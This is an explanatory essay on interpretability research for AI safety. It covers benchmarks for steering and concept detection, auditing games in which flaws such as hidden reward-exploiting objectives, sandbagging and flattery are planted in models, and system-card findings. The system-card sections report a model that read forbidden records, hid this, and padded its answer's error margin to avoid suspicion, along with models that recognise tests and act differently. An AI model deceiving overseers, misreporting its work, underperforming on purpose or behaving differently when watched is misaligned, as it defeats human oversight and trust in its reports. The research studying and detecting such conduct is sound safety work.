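*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, 500 for each of four layers (two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B). Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.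 A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept over and over.

The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
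| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection, so the published labels caused much of the poor detection. But SAEs still only matched a method that counts words, and steering did not improve at all. A feature that is active when a concept is present may have little effect on whether the model produces that concept.

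Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had on the original benchmark, though still below prompting.

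This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the earlier averages suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is generous to them. Prompting also scored higher with the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too if the researchers had run it again. They also kept only the best matches, so a user who wants a particular concept may find no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful for checking labels. If steering with a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably not an accident of one dataset.

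### Finding a planted flaw

Detection and steering both start with a known concept, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers simulate this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reviews two games from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how training rewarded it. In the other, teams that could see only the models' outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

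People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The 14 behaviours they planted in Llama 3.3 70B included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model to deny it gave 56 models. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

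With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0 percent. Two other tools that also used prompts from a second model and worked only through the target's inputs and outputs reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than this. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the target towards honesty was harmful overall because it often made the target admit to faults it did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

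SAEs helped a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the SAE showed features for the format of competition problems. The agent didn't work out what these features meant and asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

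The best tool may not work as well on ordinary models either. It found over 80 percent of the behaviours that models had learned from synthetic documents, presumably because a model trained on documents about its flaw will sometimes reproduce those documents. It helped much less when models had learned the behaviour from example conversations. Across all the tools, average success ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest.

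### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use these tools on models before release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, contains a long section on the model's internals. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, reports that Anthropic also used SAE features for concepts such as deception to flag transcripts during training.

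In one case, a model was told not to read certain records, but a search it wrote too broadly returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without disclosing this and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Meanwhile, SAE features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in plain English, produced a similar description. This evidence is consistent, but the model had also written that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so someone reading its reasoning could have caught the deception without examining its activations. This happened in an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final one.

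Internal evidence adds more when the model writes nothing suspicious. In simulated conversations designed to test the model's behaviour, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6 percent of its turns, usually without saying so. In real coding sessions at the company, it found them in 7 of about 2,700 turns. The lower rate suggests that the verbalizer did not report test recognition indiscriminately, although ordinary coding is also less dramatic than the tests. A separate probe for test recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

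To test whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, Anthropic suppressed directions connected with being tested or watched in an earlier version. Cooperation with harmful instructions rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This causal test is useful and doesn't require a complete account of the model. But it only shows what happens without those particular directions, and the model might represent being tested in other ways.

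Steering also showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. One feature seemed to represent unsafe and risky code. In a transcript where the model had searched for login credentials, increasing this feature's activity reduced the searching because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Decreasing it also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered looking for credentials. An engineer who knew only the label would probably have expected the two changes to have opposite effects.

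Anthropic draws fairly cautious conclusions from this evidence. According to *Section 4a*, from the same summary, the card reports no coherent misaligned goals but says that the remaining risks are not negligible. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based part of its verdict on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Such a comparison saves work, but its reliability depends on how well the tests detect new problems.

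*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of another card, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. It says the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It also points out that most of the evaluating models came from the same family as the model under evaluation, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

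### What should the field aim for?

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that bottom-up interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its smallest parts, is misguided. They said that a large model is a complex system that may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work had produced few practical results. They recommended studying a model from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts or behaviour.

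Circuits that change with a prompt's wording support the first half of this argument. The benchmarks give less support to the alternative, since they suggest that giving up on small parts does not by itself produce better tools. Linear artificial tomography, a top-down method that finds a concept's direction from differences between whole activation vectors, scored 0.127 for steering on AxBench, below the SAEs. The simpler difference of averages scored higher but was still far behind prompting.

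Chris Potts of Stanford defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He notes that in 2013, researchers found a better image network by examining what an existing one responded to. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for non-transformer models such as Mamba. These examples are evidence that interpretability has been useful, but for building better models, not for checking whether a model is safe.

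Neel Nanda draws a different lesson from the same disappointments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that researchers can score today. He advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only after these have failed. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised when it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

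*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this approach will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods require a lot of resources, and if researchers judge them only by whether they beat simple baselines, only methods that improve a score will survive, whether or not they explain anything. This risk is real because a method can need years of work before it is competitive. But without such tests, researchers could easily have kept assuming that SAEs would generalise better than linear probes.

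Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defends the field's original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that the field has been finding simpler and more faithful circuits. His team's bracket-counting circuit is a good example, but so far such results come from small models trained to be easy to explain.

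Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can influence the order in which things happen. He wants developers to understand their models before those models become too powerful. One of his reasons, according to a reader's notes on the essay (*Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*), is that developers who don't know why a model acts as it does may miss signs that it is deceptive or seeking power. This urgency is a reason to spend more on interpretability, but it doesn't show which of the two approaches to fund. If time is very short, it may even favour probes, because they already work.

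Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same list of failures. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, listed the flaws of SAEs among the field's open problems. A few months later, Nanda's team cited that list as one reason to expect less from SAEs. In 2026, opinion moved in both directions. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs could have done better on AxBench, and Cammarata's essay on neurons renewed hopes of mapping a whole network, but Nanda remained doubtful.

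### The cost of starting again

Because findings often don't carry over between models, researchers have to redo much of the work for each new model, rather than explaining one thoroughly and only checking the next. For SAEs and transcoders, this means training the tool, which can be expensive, then labelling its features and testing the labels. Translating features from an older model makes the training cheaper, but researchers still have to test the labels.

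Findings should carry over more easily when an existing model is updated, since fine-tuned models keep most of their parent's coordinates. But Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature could keep its direction and label after an update but influence the model differently. These changes also made it hard to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had increased during post-training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases gave a better explanation.

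A reassuring result may not last long either. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour changed little. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos card, and suppressing its representation of being tested reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier Claude model.

Outsiders also can't examine the weights of closed models, so they have to rely on the developer's account or on experiments with open models. AxBench shows that results can differ substantially even within one model family. For steering, ReFT-r1 scored 0.57 and prompting 0.71 in Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 9B they scored 0.52 and 1.07. Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have greatly underestimated prompting's advantage in the larger one. A leading closed model may differ from both in size, design and training, so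 experiments on small open models are better for suggesting what to test than for predicting the result.

Limited transfer matters little when researchers are studying something other than the model itself. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can use an SAE on a small open model to find flaws in a dataset before training a larger model on it. The question marks would have been in the data regardless of which model processed it.

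### Can AI agents do the repetition?

AI agents can take on the work of repeating analyses, and the auditing experiments show that this is possible on a large scale. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 setups on 56 models with 16 runs each, a total of 11,648 investigations, which is more than human teams could have done. Goodfire's agents also wrote descriptions of neurons that predicted most of the neurons' strong activations.

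The agents were tireless but much less reliable. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the target continue plain text, they never tried it. When one model grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, the agents mistook this for flattery, even though the summaries they read described it directly. These weaknesses may be temporary, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the researchers expect better agents to need less help. More capable agents might also get more out of SAEs, if the problem is in interpreting the features rather than in the features themselves.

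Checking the agents' work will be harder to automate. To make the SAE and activation-oracle tools usable, the researchers had to filter their output in several stages, which they refined on models whose flaws they knew. An agent auditing a new commercial model has no known flaws to learn from. Developers could plant a few in a copy of each new model and measure how many the agent finds, but the result would depend on how they planted them, as the wide range in success rates shows. Automation therefore makes an audit easy to repeat without establishing how much to trust its result on a new model.

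### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Many uses of interpretability don't require a complete explanation. A probe for harmful requests only has to be right often enough, and its developers can measure its accuracy on labelled examples. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 11 would be correct, but a slower check would then have to cover only about 1,100 requests instead of a million. The developers can use the probe without knowing how the model represents harm, though they should test it again after each model update.

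An incomplete tool can also help debug a model if someone can check its suggestions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, helped its researchers find the training data responsible. If the description had been wrong, the researchers could have found out by looking at the data.

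Ruling out deception is much harder, because it requires evidence about everything the model might do. When Mythos Preview wrote the search that exposed the answer, no concerning features were active, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an honest accident. That explanation is plausible, but the features would also have been inactive if the SAE had no feature for what the model was doing, or if a narrower feature had absorbed that case. An inactive feature therefore gives an investigator much less to check against the model's behaviour than an active one, such as a feature for avoiding suspicion.

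The full understanding that Gao hopes for could in principle close this gap, but Nanda does not expect it to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, excerpted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, and he argues for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Smith and colleagues think that a decent approximation to a model's computation might be enough to detect deception. They may be right, but detecting some deceptive models achieves less than showing that a particular model is not deceptive.

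A portfolio of methods gives more confidence when the methods fail on different models. If three tests each miss half of all deceptive models, one deceptive model in eight will pass all three when their failures are independent, but half will pass when the tests all miss the same models. A probe, an SAE and a verbalizer all read the same activations, and an AI judge from the same family as the target model may interpret their output, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Researchers could measure how much the failures overlap on models with planted flaws, but they would have to assume that the overlap is similar in models whose flaws arose by accident.
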